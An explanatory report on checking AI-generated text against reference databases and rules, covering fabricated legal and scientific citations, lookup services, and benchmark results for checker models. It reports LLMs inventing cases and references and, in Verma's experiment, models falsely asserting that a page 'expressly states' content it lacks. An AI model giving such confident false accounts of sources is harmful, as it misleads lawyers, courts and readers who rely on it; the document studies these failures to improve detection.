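# Checking AI Outputs Against Reference Databases and Compliance Rules

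## What is checked, against what, and why

Automatic output checking uses software, called a checker, to compare text from an AI system with an authoritative record or written rules before a person relies on it. The text usually comes from a large language model (LLM), a system that learned to produce text by predicting it piece by piece. An LLM can produce a hallucination, which is a statement or citation that looks real but is invented or false. The checker's reference database is a maintained collection of records that a field treats as authoritative, such as court opinions, drug interactions or bibliographic entries.

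The best-known failure to check an AI output occurred in *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury suit against an airline in the federal court in Manhattan. To argue that Roberto Mata had not sued too late, his lawyers relied first on *Varghese v. China South Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339, supposedly a 2019 decision of a federal appeals court. ChatGPT had made it up, along with five other opinions that the lawyers filed. A search in any database of court opinions would have shown that the case did not exist. Mata's lawyers did not withdraw the filing even after the airline's lawyers identified the fakes, as the Louisiana Law Blog (2023) recounts. According to the ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*, the judge ordered two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to every judge whom the fake opinions named as author. In *Opinion and Order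 on Sanctions*, however, the judge, Castel (2023), saw "nothing inherently improper" in using a reliable AI tool.

### The count of court decisions, and its trend

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps the standard count of such cases. It stood at 2,334 in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, as *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* counts decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which someone alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it, so it leaves out fake citations that no judge noticed.

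Researchers differ on whether filings with hallucinated citations are still increasing. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), a Princeton University paper, reports that they are growing steadily. Charlotin said in the spring of 2026, in Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, that growth had looked exponential until the previous autumn and had since reached "a plateau of around 350, 400 decisions a quarter." His later figures show a decline. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth.

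Much of this disagreement comes from what each side plots. The Princeton graph is cumulative, so it would keep rising even if courts found only one fake citation a year. The Princeton list also includes Charlotin's cases, so the two are not independent. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) found a strong upward trend from May 2023 to mid-December 2025, and the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, wrote in February that the problem "shows no sign of abating." Most likely, the number of new decisions rose through 2025 and has fallen during 2026.

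The counts for the latest quarters may rise, though. Those for the first two quarters are now above the range that Charlotin gave in the spring, which suggests that he adds decisions after the fact. Still, 117 cases by 23 November is a pace of about 200 for the whole quarter, and late additions would have to nearly double that figure to match the third quarter.

Why the number fell is less clear. Charlotin credits better models and tools, but Liu and colleagues found that newer versions of a model do not always hallucinate less. They gave the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight successive default versions of free ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 resulting case citations. About 25% were hallucinated in the early GPT-3.5 versions, 1.23% in a GPT-4o version from mid-2024, and 6.57% in GPT-5.1, from late 2025. Newer versions also put more citations into each document. Still newer models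 have since come out, and UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references* relays a *Nature* report that the latest ones hardly ever invent academic references, though that analysis is a blog post without peer review, and academic references are not case law. Lawyers who look up citations before filing would also lower the count, even if the models had not changed, and the count alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

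Medicine showed no comparable fall in the latest data. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* describes an audit of 2.47 million biomedical papers by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues. They found about four fabricated references per 10,000 papers throughout 2023 and 56.9 per 10,000 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Papers take months to be published, so any improvement in the models would show up late in these figures.

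### The steps of a checking system

Liu and colleagues give an example of a false citation that helps illustrate how a checker works: "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993)".

1. **Split the output into items.** The software picks out whatever it can check. Here that means the case name, the volume (995), the series of law reports (F.2d), the first page (348) and the pinpoint citation, which gives the exact pages (352–53). In a clinical summary the items might be drug names and doses. An item that the software fails to pick out gets no check. The free web lookup on CourtListener, a database of US court opinions, takes only the first citation it finds in a pasted passage, as Hicks explains; checking a whole brief at once requires the version for developers.
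2. **Normalise them.** The software converts each item into the form that the database uses. "F. 2d" and "F.2d" have to become the same string, a drug's brand name has to become its ingredient, and thousands of dollars have to become dollars.
3. **Compare them with the reference.** There is a real case at 995 F.2d 348, but it is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*
4. **Return a result.** The useful results are "match", "mismatch" and "not found". In this example the number matches and the name does not, so a checker that compared only numbers would have let the citation through. A warning that an item may be wrong is a flag. "Not found" is an ambiguous one: the model may have invented the item, or the database may have a coverage gap, meaning that something real is missing from it.
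5. **Send the result on,** either to a person or back to the model for correction.

The last step, acting on the results of a check, can undo the earlier ones. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk caught fabricated quotations in a draft written by the chatbot Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to fix them and filed the result without reading it. The judge then found seven quotations that were missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented them, and fined him $1,000. Corrected text is new output, so it has to be checked again. Sending results to a person also has a weakness, because people tend to accept a machine's result, or the lack of a warning, without enough checking of their own (automation bias).

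### Existence, support and rules

In *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority*, the barrister Matthew Lee writes of citations in court submissions that "the authority must exist and it must say what you claim it says." His two conditions also apply in other fields, and each requires a different check.

An **existence check** looks up a cited item in the reference database to see whether it is there and matches its description. A search for *Varghese* is an example. In medicine, Topaz's team counted a reference as fabricated if its title did not appear in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex or Google Scholar. In finance, a checker could search the securities regulator's public register for the annual report that an analyst's note cites.

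A **support check** tests whether a real source says what the output claims it says. Liu and colleagues cite a brief in *Jakes v. Youngblood*, a 2025 case in Pennsylvania, in which a lawyer relied on a real decision, *Blackwell v. Eskin*, for a point about what someone suing over damaging statements must show. The decision doesn't address that point. Such a citation passes a lookup, and Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that it also passes a search in KeyCite, a commercial service that tracks whether later courts have overturned a case. In medicine, a summary might cite a real trial in adults for a children's dose. In finance, it might cite a genuine annual report for revenue growth of 12% when the accounts show 2%.

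A **rule check** tests whether an output is consistent with written requirements, even if the output cites nothing. For example, if an output advises that a passenger can still sue an airline, a checker can compare the dates with the two-year limit in the Montreal Convention, the treaty behind the argument in *Mata*. It could also compare a suggested prescription with a hospital protocol that bars the drug below a certain level of kidney function, or a loan recommendation with a credit policy that caps debt payments at 40% of income. Someone must first translate the rule from ordinary language into logic or code that a computer can evaluate. This step, called formalisation, can also introduce errors.

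Some mistakes pass all of these checks. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models wrote briefs that conceded points the client did not need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Every case cited in such a brief can be real and accurately described. To fix a weak argument, she recommends a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

Tools for checking work against references and rules are much older than LLMs. Citators, which track how later courts treated a decision, go back to the printed lists that Frank Shepard began selling to American lawyers in the 1870s. Hospitals were using computers to screen prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations in the 1970s. In 1986 Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues published a version of the British Nationality Act as a computer program that could work out whether a person was a citizen. Invented citations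 also predate LLMs, though few early examples are known. Liu and colleagues found a US court discussing one in 2009. People built these tools to check work by other people, who rarely invent a source outright. LLMs invent sources more often and more convincingly. In one urology paper from Topaz's audit, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated, and all of them closely fitted the paper's narrow surgical subject.

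### Why giving the model sources is not enough

Developers can also intervene before the model writes. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a database for relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question, so it can draw on sources as well as its training. This greatly reduces invented references. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) cites a 2023 thesis in which even early academic search tools of this kind fabricated no references. The remaining small errors, such as a wrong publication year, typically come from faulty catalogue data.

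Retrieval only controls which text the model is given. The model can still misdescribe a passage, attach it to the wrong claim or add something from memory. The most commonly quoted figures come from Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in commercial legal research tools built on RAG, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports. Their broad definition of hallucination included false assertions that a source supports a proposition, so the figures do not mean that a third of the cited cases were fake.

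The figure is also old. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) warns that the study appears to have tested earlier versions of the products. The article also cites *United States v. Farris*, in which a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, an AI tool on Thomson Reuters' legal research platform Westlaw, apparently after August 2025. One case cannot establish an error rate, but it shows that a specialised tool and a large database did not keep errors out of a filing.

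A retrieved passage may also come from a decision that a later court has set aside, and even a faithful summary of it will then misstate the law. Better retrieval from the same collection would not solve this problem. A check after generation examines each item in the finished text and can use a database that the model had no access to. If the check uses the same database as the retrieval step, it has the same gaps.

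### How to measure a checker

Three numbers describe how well a checker works. **Recall** is the share of real errors that it flags. **Precision** is the share of its flags that point to real errors. The **false positive rate** is the share of correct items that it wrongly flags. Suppose a checker goes through 1,000 citations, of which 50 are wrong (a little below the rate that Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.1):

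| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong citations | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Correct citations | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Recall is 40 out of 50, or 80%, so the check missed ten wrong citations. The false positive rate is 95 out of 950, or 10%. Precision is 40 out of 135, or about 30%, so a reviewer who follows up every flag will find nothing wrong in about seven cases out of ten.

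Precision is easily confused with the false positive rate because both involve false flags, but only precision depends on how common errors are in the material. If the same checker is given 1,000 citations and 500 are wrong, it will raise 400 true flags and 50 false ones. Its precision rises to 89%, although the checker is no better than before. Published tests often contain far more errors than real documents do (Liu and colleagues put errors into half of the brief excerpts in their benchmark), so a precision figure from a test can greatly overstate a checker's precision on real documents.

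The rarer the errors, the larger the share of flags that are false. Topaz's team checked 97.1 million references and counted 4,046 as fabricated, or roughly one in 24,000. Among these references, a checker that wrongly flagged one correct reference in a thousand would raise about 97,000 false flags, against at most 4,046 true ones.

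## Looking up citations in a reference database

For most citations, an existence check is a simple lookup with a yes-or-no answer. The hard ones are those that the database can't match.

### From a line of text to a result

CourtListener's lookup service for developers shows how such a check works. The service covered nearly ten million citations when Lissner (2024) announced it in *Combat Hallucinations and Look Up Citations with our New API*. It now covers 18,119,492, according to *Citation Lookup and Verification API*, the current documentation from Free Law Project, the non-profit that runs CourtListener. In May, the collection held over nine million decisions from more than 2,000 courts (Free Law Project, 2026). Citations outnumber decisions because several publishers print the same decision. For example, *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*, a 2009 US Supreme Court decision, is cited as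 both 558 U.S. 100 and 130 S. Ct. 599.

The service first extracts the citations with Eyecite, a program that looks for a volume number, the abbreviation of a series of law reports (a "reporter") and a page number. The service doesn't look up statutes, law journal articles or back-references such as "id.", which means "the same source as before", so it wouldn't flag a brief that cites an invented statute.

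Eyecite then normalises the citations it has found, changing "576 US 644" to "576 U.S. 644". Some abbreviations remain ambiguous. "1 H. 150" could refer to Handy's Ohio Reports, the Hawaii Reports or Hill's New York Reports, and two of those series have a case at that volume and page.

Next, the service queries the database and returns one of five codes for each citation:

| Code | Meaning | Example |
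|---|---|---|
| 200 | Found | 576 U.S. 644 (*Obergefell v. Hodges*) |
| 300 | More than one match | 1 H. 150 |
| 400 | Unknown reporter | 33 Umbrella 422 |
| 404 | Valid form, but no match in CourtListener | 1 U.S. 200 |
| 429 | Not looked up | Any citation after the 250th in one request |

Developers have to handle the last code with care. If their software ignores it, the end of a long brief goes unchecked.

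A 404 can also come from a badly formed query. In one test by Liu and colleagues, an AI system looked up "130 S. Ct. at 608-09", a shortened citation to two pages of *Mohawk*. The service searched for a case at page 608 and found none, because *Mohawk* begins on page 599. The AI system then tried page 599 and found the case.

A 200 response means only that some decision has that number. The service returns the decision's name but doesn't compare it with the name in the brief, so the developer has to add that step. Comparing the court and year isn't enough, because a false citation can match a real decision on both. The false citation to *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* has the same number, court and year as *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*, a real Second Circuit decision from 1993, so only the name reveals the error.

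After a mismatch, the checker must decide whether the model invented the case or someone mistyped the number of a real one. Liu and colleagues found more than ten such typing errors in briefs that lawyers had filed before ChatGPT existed, including "216 F.3d 659" where the lawyer meant 276 F.3d 659. A search by name, court and year can often distinguish typing errors from invented cases, though a name as generic as *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* may bring up several decisions that someone has to read. The Princeton team counted every mismatch as a hallucination. That is reasonable for text straight from ChatGPT, but in a brief that a person had edited, it would count some typing errors as inventions.

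Case names are hard to compare because lawyers abbreviate them. CiteCheck AI, a commercial tool that relies on CourtListener, requires names to be at least 80% similar. LawSites' *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail-Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025) reports a hands-on test in which the tool caught every fake case in the *Mata* filing in about 50 seconds. The tool also rejected a real citation to *Detroit Free Press Inc. v. U.S. Dep't of Justice*, because the database spells out "United States Department of Justice" and the two names were only 71.7% similar. A 70% threshold would have accepted the citation but also let through more wrong names. Expanding the standard abbreviations before comparing names would avoid that trade-off.

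### The Princeton benchmark

Liu and colleagues tested whether language models could go beyond a lookup and check page numbers, quotations and claims about what a decision says. Their benchmark, LePhantomCite, published in June 2026, contains 1,300 short excerpts. A thousand come from 245 briefs that lawyers filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, and the team put errors into half of these excerpts. The other 300 are statements by LLMs about what a real case decided. The team checked them all by hand in Westlaw and found only 42 correct.

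The excerpts contain 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 have one of five types of error:

| Error type | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 158 | "133 S. Ct. 1017" became "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183" |
| Case name mismatch | 189 | *Cinel v. Connick*, 15 F.3d 1338, became *Boone v. Vinson*, 15 F.3d 1338 |
| Wrong pinpoint citation | 177 | Page 514 became page 511 |
| Misquotation | 167 | "falls within those carve-outs" became "resides within those exclusions" |
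| Misrepresented content | 416 | A statement about "these rules" became one about "any private policies" |

The team tested five models on 390 of the excerpts, both with and without search tools. Without the tools, a model had only the excerpt and what it had learned in training. With them, it worked as an agent, choosing each next step itself, up to a limit of 30. It could look up a citation in CourtListener, search the web, or open a decision and search the text. After each step, it updated a list that marked every citation, quotation and legal claim as correct, hallucinated or pending. The team also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's agent program, with the model Opus 4.8 and similar search tools.

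| System | Precision with search | Recall with search | Precision without | Recall without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 40.8% | 84.4% | 36.9% | 58.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 66.9% | 25.3% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.9% | 65.0% | 45.9% | 31.5% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 76.1% | 62.8% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 21.1% | 55.1% | 14.9% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.0% | 41.1% | 14.6% | 35.1% |

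Search tools raised recall for all five models that ran both with and without them, but lowered precision for three. Gemini's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 32.0% to 27.0%. One likely reason is that searching produces more "not found" results, which weaker models often treated as proof that a citation was invented.

GPT-5 found the most errors, but about six in ten of its flags were false. Claude Code missed more than a third of the errors, but about three in four of its flags were right, and it had the highest F1 score (68.8%, against 55.0% for GPT-5). A lawyer about to file a brief might rather check GPT-5's long list of flags than miss a fake citation, but a clerk who screens hundreds of filings might not have time to.

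The comparison doesn't show which model is better, because Claude Code ran in a different program from the others. GPT-5 may also have had a slight advantage. The team reviewed GPT-5's false flags for several error types, found that some pointed to typos in the original briefs, and corrected the answer key. The team doesn't describe a similar review for the other systems. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since, so these scores no longer represent the best available.

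Recall varied widely by type of error (all figures are with search tools):

| Error type | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3.6-27B | Claude Code | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93.5% | 83.9% | 58.1% |
| Case name mismatch | 100% | 100% | 96.5% | 83.8% | 84.2% | 49.1% |
| Wrong pinpoint citation | 52.8% | 18.9% | 50.9% | 3.6% | 26.4% | 18.9% |
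| Misquotation | 95.2% | 78.6% | 64.3% | 71.7% | 42.9% | 31.0% |
| Misrepresented content | 83.2% | 60.3% | 48.9% | 66.4% | 51.1% | 45.8% |

There are no matching precision figures, because the models marked the passages that they thought were wrong without naming the type of error.

The perfect scores for non-existent citations probably overstate how well these systems would do on real filings. To ensure that the citations didn't exist, the team used reporters that don't exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th", with random volume and page numbers. A list of real reporters is enough to reject such a citation. ChatGPT's fake citations in *Mata* were harder to spot. *Varghese*, for instance, had a plausible number in a real reporter.

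In Liu and colleagues' results, five of the six systems did worst on pinpoint citations, although the researchers conclude that misrepresented content is the hardest type to detect. Much of the difficulty with pinpoint citations comes from gaps in the data. For many cases, only Westlaw and its competitor LexisNexis have the page numbers, and 19.9% of the decisions the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text.

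Other misses had nothing to do with the database. GPT-5 reached the 30-step limit on 29.5% of excerpts, and running out of steps caused 36.7% of the misses the team analysed. It wasted many steps by looking up the same citation more than once, which it did in 39.7% of excerpts, often after a search had failed. Another 30.6% of the misses came from lapses such as stopping early or answering in the wrong format.

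These limits would matter more for a full brief. GPT-5 took 15.3 steps per excerpt on average, and the excerpts average three to four citations, so it needed roughly four steps per citation. The longest brief the team collected has more than 1,000 citations. At the same rate, GPT-5 would need over 4,000 steps to check it, although repeated citations to the same case would save some steps.

### Why "not found" is weak evidence

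The test excerpts included 132 correct citations that CourtListener's lookup couldn't find. The team had left these unaltered, so any flag on them was false. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them, Qwen3.6-27B 62.1%, Qwen3-8B 46.2%, GPT-OSS 120B 40.9%, GPT-5 25.0% and Claude Code 10.9%.

The more careful systems checked other sources before deciding. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the 132 this way and left 33 undecided. One of the citations it confirmed was *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442. The "WL" marks a number that Westlaw assigns to decisions in its own collection, and CourtListener returned nothing for it. GPT-5 searched the web and found a federal court document that cited the same case under the same number. Such confirmation may become less reliable as invented citations spread, because one filing can copy a fake from another. Claude Code often searched for the decision by its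 content instead, which can show that the case exists but not that the Westlaw number is right.

Such gaps are common. Liu and colleagues collected briefs containing 27,949 distinct citations, and CourtListener couldn't find 2,854 of them, or about 10%. Most of those were Westlaw or LexisNexis numbers.

As a rough calculation, suppose an LLM drafts text with 1,000 citations and invents 66 of them, about the rate the team measured for GPT-5.1. If the database lacks 10% of the 934 real ones, about 93 real citations will come back as "not found", along with at most 66 invented ones. More than half of the "not found" results would be for real cases. With the best of the older models, which invented 1.23% of its citations, the share would be about nine in ten.

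A failed lookup is much stronger evidence of a fake citation when the database holds the whole series. The Federal Reporter numbers the pages of each volume in sequence, so anyone with volume 925 of its third series can see what is on page 1339, where *Varghese* was supposed to begin. That page falls within a real decision, *J.D. v. Azar*. Nobody can check a Westlaw number this way without access to Westlaw. A good checker would report that it can't check Westlaw numbers, and use "not found" only for series that it holds in full. In the test by LawSites, CiteCheck AI gave the same message for real citations that had only a Westlaw number as for citations that the reviewer had made up.

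Paid databases cover much of what free ones miss. Westlaw can look up its own citation numbers, and it has the page numbers that free copies often lack. Commercial services also track whether a decision is still good law, which CourtListener doesn't yet do. But they routinely charge up to $100 per query, according to Liu and colleagues, and most people courts catch with invented citations have no lawyer and often no subscription.

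The team couldn't find a few of the original citations even in Westlaw, but wasn't confident that the cases didn't exist. It therefore accepted either answer for those.

This problem is smaller in Canada, where CanLII, a free database run by the country's law societies, is generally complete for court decisions after 2001. An Ontario tribunal could therefore write that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

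### References in scientific papers

Scientific references have no standard number that works like the volume, reporter and page in a legal citation. Many papers have a DOI, a permanent identifier that publishers register, but authors often leave it out. Checkers therefore rely mainly on titles, because authors usually give them in full but shorten people's names and journal names in many different ways.

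HalluCiteChecker, a free program for finding invented references, is a simple example. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCiteChecker*, describe how it extracts the reference list from a PDF, labels the parts of each reference and compares the title with three databases of computer science and related fields. It scores the similarity of two titles as

similarity = 1 − *d* / *L*

where *d* is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one title into the other and *L* is the length of the longer title. The program flags a reference if no title in the databases scores at least 0.9. A 60-character title can thus contain six wrong characters and still pass. If the author leaves out a 20-character subtitle, however, the score drops to 0.67 and the program flags a real paper. The program runs on an ordinary laptop without an internet connection, so reviewers can use it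 without uploading a confidential manuscript.

Other tools, such as CheckIfExist, search more widely. CheckIfExist first queries Crossref, a register of more than 140 million works with DOIs, then Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex if the match is poor or something looks wrong. It uses several databases because none covers the whole literature, and Crossref may lack preprints, regional journals and older work (Abbonato, 2026). It also compares authors, because LLMs often attach invented names to real titles. When the title matches but some authors don't, it subtracts half of the shortfall in author similarity from the title score. A citation with a perfect title match but only half the authors right scores 100 − 0.5 × 50 = 75, before further deductions.

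Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five such tools at GESIS, a German social science institute. They checked 104 references from three documents by hand and found problems in 33. These ranged from references that they couldn't verify to wrong authors and broken DOIs. Their counts give these rates:

| Tool | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
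|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 97% (32 of 33) | 51% (36 of 71) | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 94% (31 of 33) | 48% (34 of 71) | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 88% (29 of 33) | 39% (28 of 71) | 51% |
| HalRef | 73% (24 of 33) | 75% (53 of 71) | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 55% (18 of 33) | 28% (20 of 71) | 47% |

RefChecker missed only one problem but flagged half of the correct references. HalRef flagged correct references slightly more often than problematic ones, so in this test its flags were no better than chance.

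The test was small, and 26 of the 33 problems came from a single document, so the ranking could easily change with other papers. It may also have been unfair to some tools. HalRef is built for the page layout of one family of conferences, and HalluCiteChecker's standard databases cover only a few fields. But all five tools wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the correct references. Badalova and Mayr advise checking every flag by hand.

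They trace the errors to several causes. The tools misread reference lists in PDFs, which can break a title across lines or pages, and are sensitive to small differences in how authors format their reference files. Their databases lack some real works, and the online services they query restrict usage. Some tools also need extra software, which users can set up incorrectly.

The database record can be wrong too. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, compared references in computing education papers with the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large publisher in the field. They examined 828 references whose authors did not seem to match the library's records. In 229 of them, the reference was correct in the published PDF but garbled in the library's data.

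A much larger study shows that references flagged by software still need to be checked by hand. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) searched for invented references in 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language technology (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025. Their software extracted 741,656 references and flagged 4,104 of them, in 2,950 papers. The researchers then searched for the flagged works by hand and confirmed at least one invented reference in 295 papers, 10% of those flagged.

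Of those 295 papers, 20 were from 2024 and 275 from 2025. The conferences also grew, but the share of affected papers still rose from 0.28% to 2.59%. The true numbers are probably higher, because the software considered only references that mentioned these conferences or the preprint server arXiv. Badalova and Mayr report that in 2026, final checks at ACL found references to non-existent work in more than 100 accepted papers.

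Of the papers with four or more flags, 77% contained an invented reference, compared with about 5% of papers with only one flag. However, most of the papers with invented references had just one or two flags. Checking only papers with four or more would have reduced the number to check from 2,950 to 77, but would have missed 236 of the 295 papers with invented references.

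## Checking whether a source supports the statement

An existence check doesn't show whether a real source supports the sentence that cites it. In one court filing, a lawyer cited *Watson v. State of California* to support the claim that a section of California's Government Code requires public bodies to summon medical care. The decision is real and discusses that section, but the court held that the section gives public bodies broad immunity, with narrow exceptions, and Watson lost. The example comes from *Solving Hallucinations with LOIS*, in which the legal software company Filevine evaluates its own checker.

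Checking a real citation involves three tests, and each needs a different tool. A text search can establish whether a quotation appears in the source. Judging whether a passage supports a claim requires a language model or a person. Checking whether a decision is still valid requires an up-to-date citator, because validity depends on how later courts have treated the decision.

### Matching quotations

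To check a quotation, software searches the source for the words between the quotation marks. It has to normalise both texts first, because a line break or a curly apostrophe can prevent a match. Lawyers mark omitted words with an ellipsis and altered letters with square brackets, so the software should split the quotation at those marks and look for the pieces in order.

Loose matching helps with titles and case names but is risky for quotations. In *Nai v. National Asset Mortgage*, a lawyer quoted a federal time limit as running "from the date of the first occurrence of the violation". The word "first" isn't in the statute, and the lawyer relied on it to argue that claims covering two tax years were too late. The two versions are 89% similar by the formula HalluCiteChecker uses for titles, and the misquotation would pass the 80% threshold CiteCheck AI applies to case names. A quotation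 checker should therefore show every difference and let a person decide whether it matters.

A source can contain the exact words a statement cites and still not support it. Ambrogi (2026), in *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite*, describes a brief that claimed a federal appeals court had ruled against "100% healed" policies, under which employees can't return to work until they have fully recovered. According to Filevine's checker, the phrase appears in the opinion only where the plaintiff asks to return to full duty. A text search would have found the phrase and raised no flag. Filevine's chief executive told Ambrogi that false support often comes from a dissent or from a summary of the case's history.

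### Verma's experiment

Verma (2026) tested how well LLMs judge support when they already have the source in *Is this Citation on Point?* The test used 2,064 case citations from court opinions and 442 from briefs, all of which an LLM had classified as direct support for a legal claim. Each model received a paragraph with one citation marked and the text of the cited decision, or only the cited page if the citation named one. This avoided the problem of missing page numbers that Liu and colleagues reported. The model then had to say whether the source supported the claim, and why.

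Verma used the original citations as correct examples and created errors in three ways:

- **Unrelated case:** a citation from a different document replaced the original.
- **Related case:** another case from earlier in the same opinion replaced the original. The data for briefs didn't include the earlier paragraphs, so this test covered only opinions.
- **Wrong page:** the case stayed the same and only the page number changed.

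Verma ran thirteen models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning, which makes fourteen configurations. They caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases. The table shows how they did on the harder errors:

| Model | Related case caught, opinions | Wrong page caught, opinions | False positive rate, opinions | Wrong page caught, briefs | False positive rate, briefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
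| GPT-4o | 91.6% | 60.6% | 34.9% | 79.6% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 90.3% | 59.8% | 13.1% | 82.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.8% | 59.5% | 43.7% | 71.8% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.2% | 59.2% | 11.9% | 74.8% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.4% | 58.3% | 11.9% | 82.7% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.5% | 56.3% | 11.0% | 82.7% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 55.5% | 11.6% | 77.0% | 14.4% |
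| GPT-5.4 | 90.2% | 48.5% | 15.6% | 64.0% | 14.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 88.6% | 47.9% | 12.8% | 68.6% | 28.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.0% | 44.3% | 7.7% | 64.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 74.6% | 43.6% | 9.8% | 59.0% | 13.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 76.3% | 42.0% | 20.0% | 59.2% | 19.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.6% | 38.4% | 11.2% | 51.5% | 16.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% | 54.0% | 5.4% |

On court opinions, the models caught 37% to 61% of the wrong pages. GPT-4o caught the most, but it also flagged more than a third of the correct citations. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged the fewest correct citations but missed the most errors. Newer and larger models weren't reliably better. Without extended reasoning, for example, GPT-5.4 caught fewer wrong pages than GPT-5.

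With reasoning, GPT-5.4 caught 11 percentage points more of the wrong pages in opinions and 18 points more in briefs, and raised slightly fewer false flags. It still missed 40% of them in opinions and 18% in briefs.

Every model caught more wrong pages in briefs than in opinions (52% to 83%). Verma suggests that briefs may make narrower claims, which would make a wrong page easier to notice, but didn't test this. The briefs contained only 145 pinpoint citations, so differences of a few points between models on briefs mean little.

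Verma had three legal analysts check samples of 23 citations from each collection, without seeing the expected answers. On average, they agreed with those answers 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. The analyst who agreed least did so 77% of the time for opinions and 70% for briefs. Some of the models' apparent misses may therefore be correct judgments, and Verma acknowledges that the true recall could be higher. But this much disagreement probably can't account for a miss rate of 40% or more.

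However, this validation is weaker than the agreement figures suggest. The analysts had the whole decision, while the models had only the cited page. All three analysts judged just ten citations from each collection. Verma's appendix also classifies seven of the ten citations from briefs as related-case errors, a type that the experiment didn't create for briefs.

Verma doesn't claim that these errors resemble the ones LLMs make when drafting. In a real brief, a wrong page number may be a typo, and a reader who opens the right case can find the passage a few pages away. Inverted holdings like the one in *Watson* are more serious, and the experiment didn't test for them directly.

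### Why the models accept a wrong page

In one example, a paragraph quotes a decision as holding that "statements must be analyzed in context" and cites page 371. The quotation is on page 364, while page 371 describes competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation anyway, and in its explanation it quoted a sentence about context that isn't on page 371.

Verma concludes that the models treat a shared topic as support. Two pages of the same decision usually concern the same dispute and often the same legal doctrine, so a wrong page looks relevant. An unrelated case usually doesn't, so the models catch nearly all of those. In one substitution that went undetected, Verma had replaced *Wesberry v. Sanders*, a decision on congressional districts, with *Bartlett v. Strickland*, which also concerns redistricting but involves a different law.

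Lawyers can't rely on the models' explanations to reveal these mistakes. In about two-thirds of the wrong-page errors that GPT-5 missed, it wrote that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that wasn't there.

A text search would have caught many of these errors without a model. Most of the wrong-page examples contain a quotation. In 92% of the examples with quotations that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words were not on the page.

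Verma also tried a stricter prompt. It told the models to check that quoted words appear on the page, to look for support for the specific claim, and not to describe a page as expressly stating something unless it does. It included an example of a wrong page from the right case. Every model then caught more wrong pages, but every model also flagged more correct citations. These four show how much the trade-off varied:

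| Model | Wrong page caught, opinions | False positive rate, opinions | Wrong page caught, briefs | False positive rate, briefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% → 51.5% | 4.1% → 5.1% | 54.0% → 77.3% | 5.4% → 7.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% → 67.7% | 11.0% → 13.7% | 82.7% → 89.2% | 11.9% → 19.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% → 73.2% | 13.1% → 19.5% | 82.0% → 89.0% | 14.4% → 21.1% |
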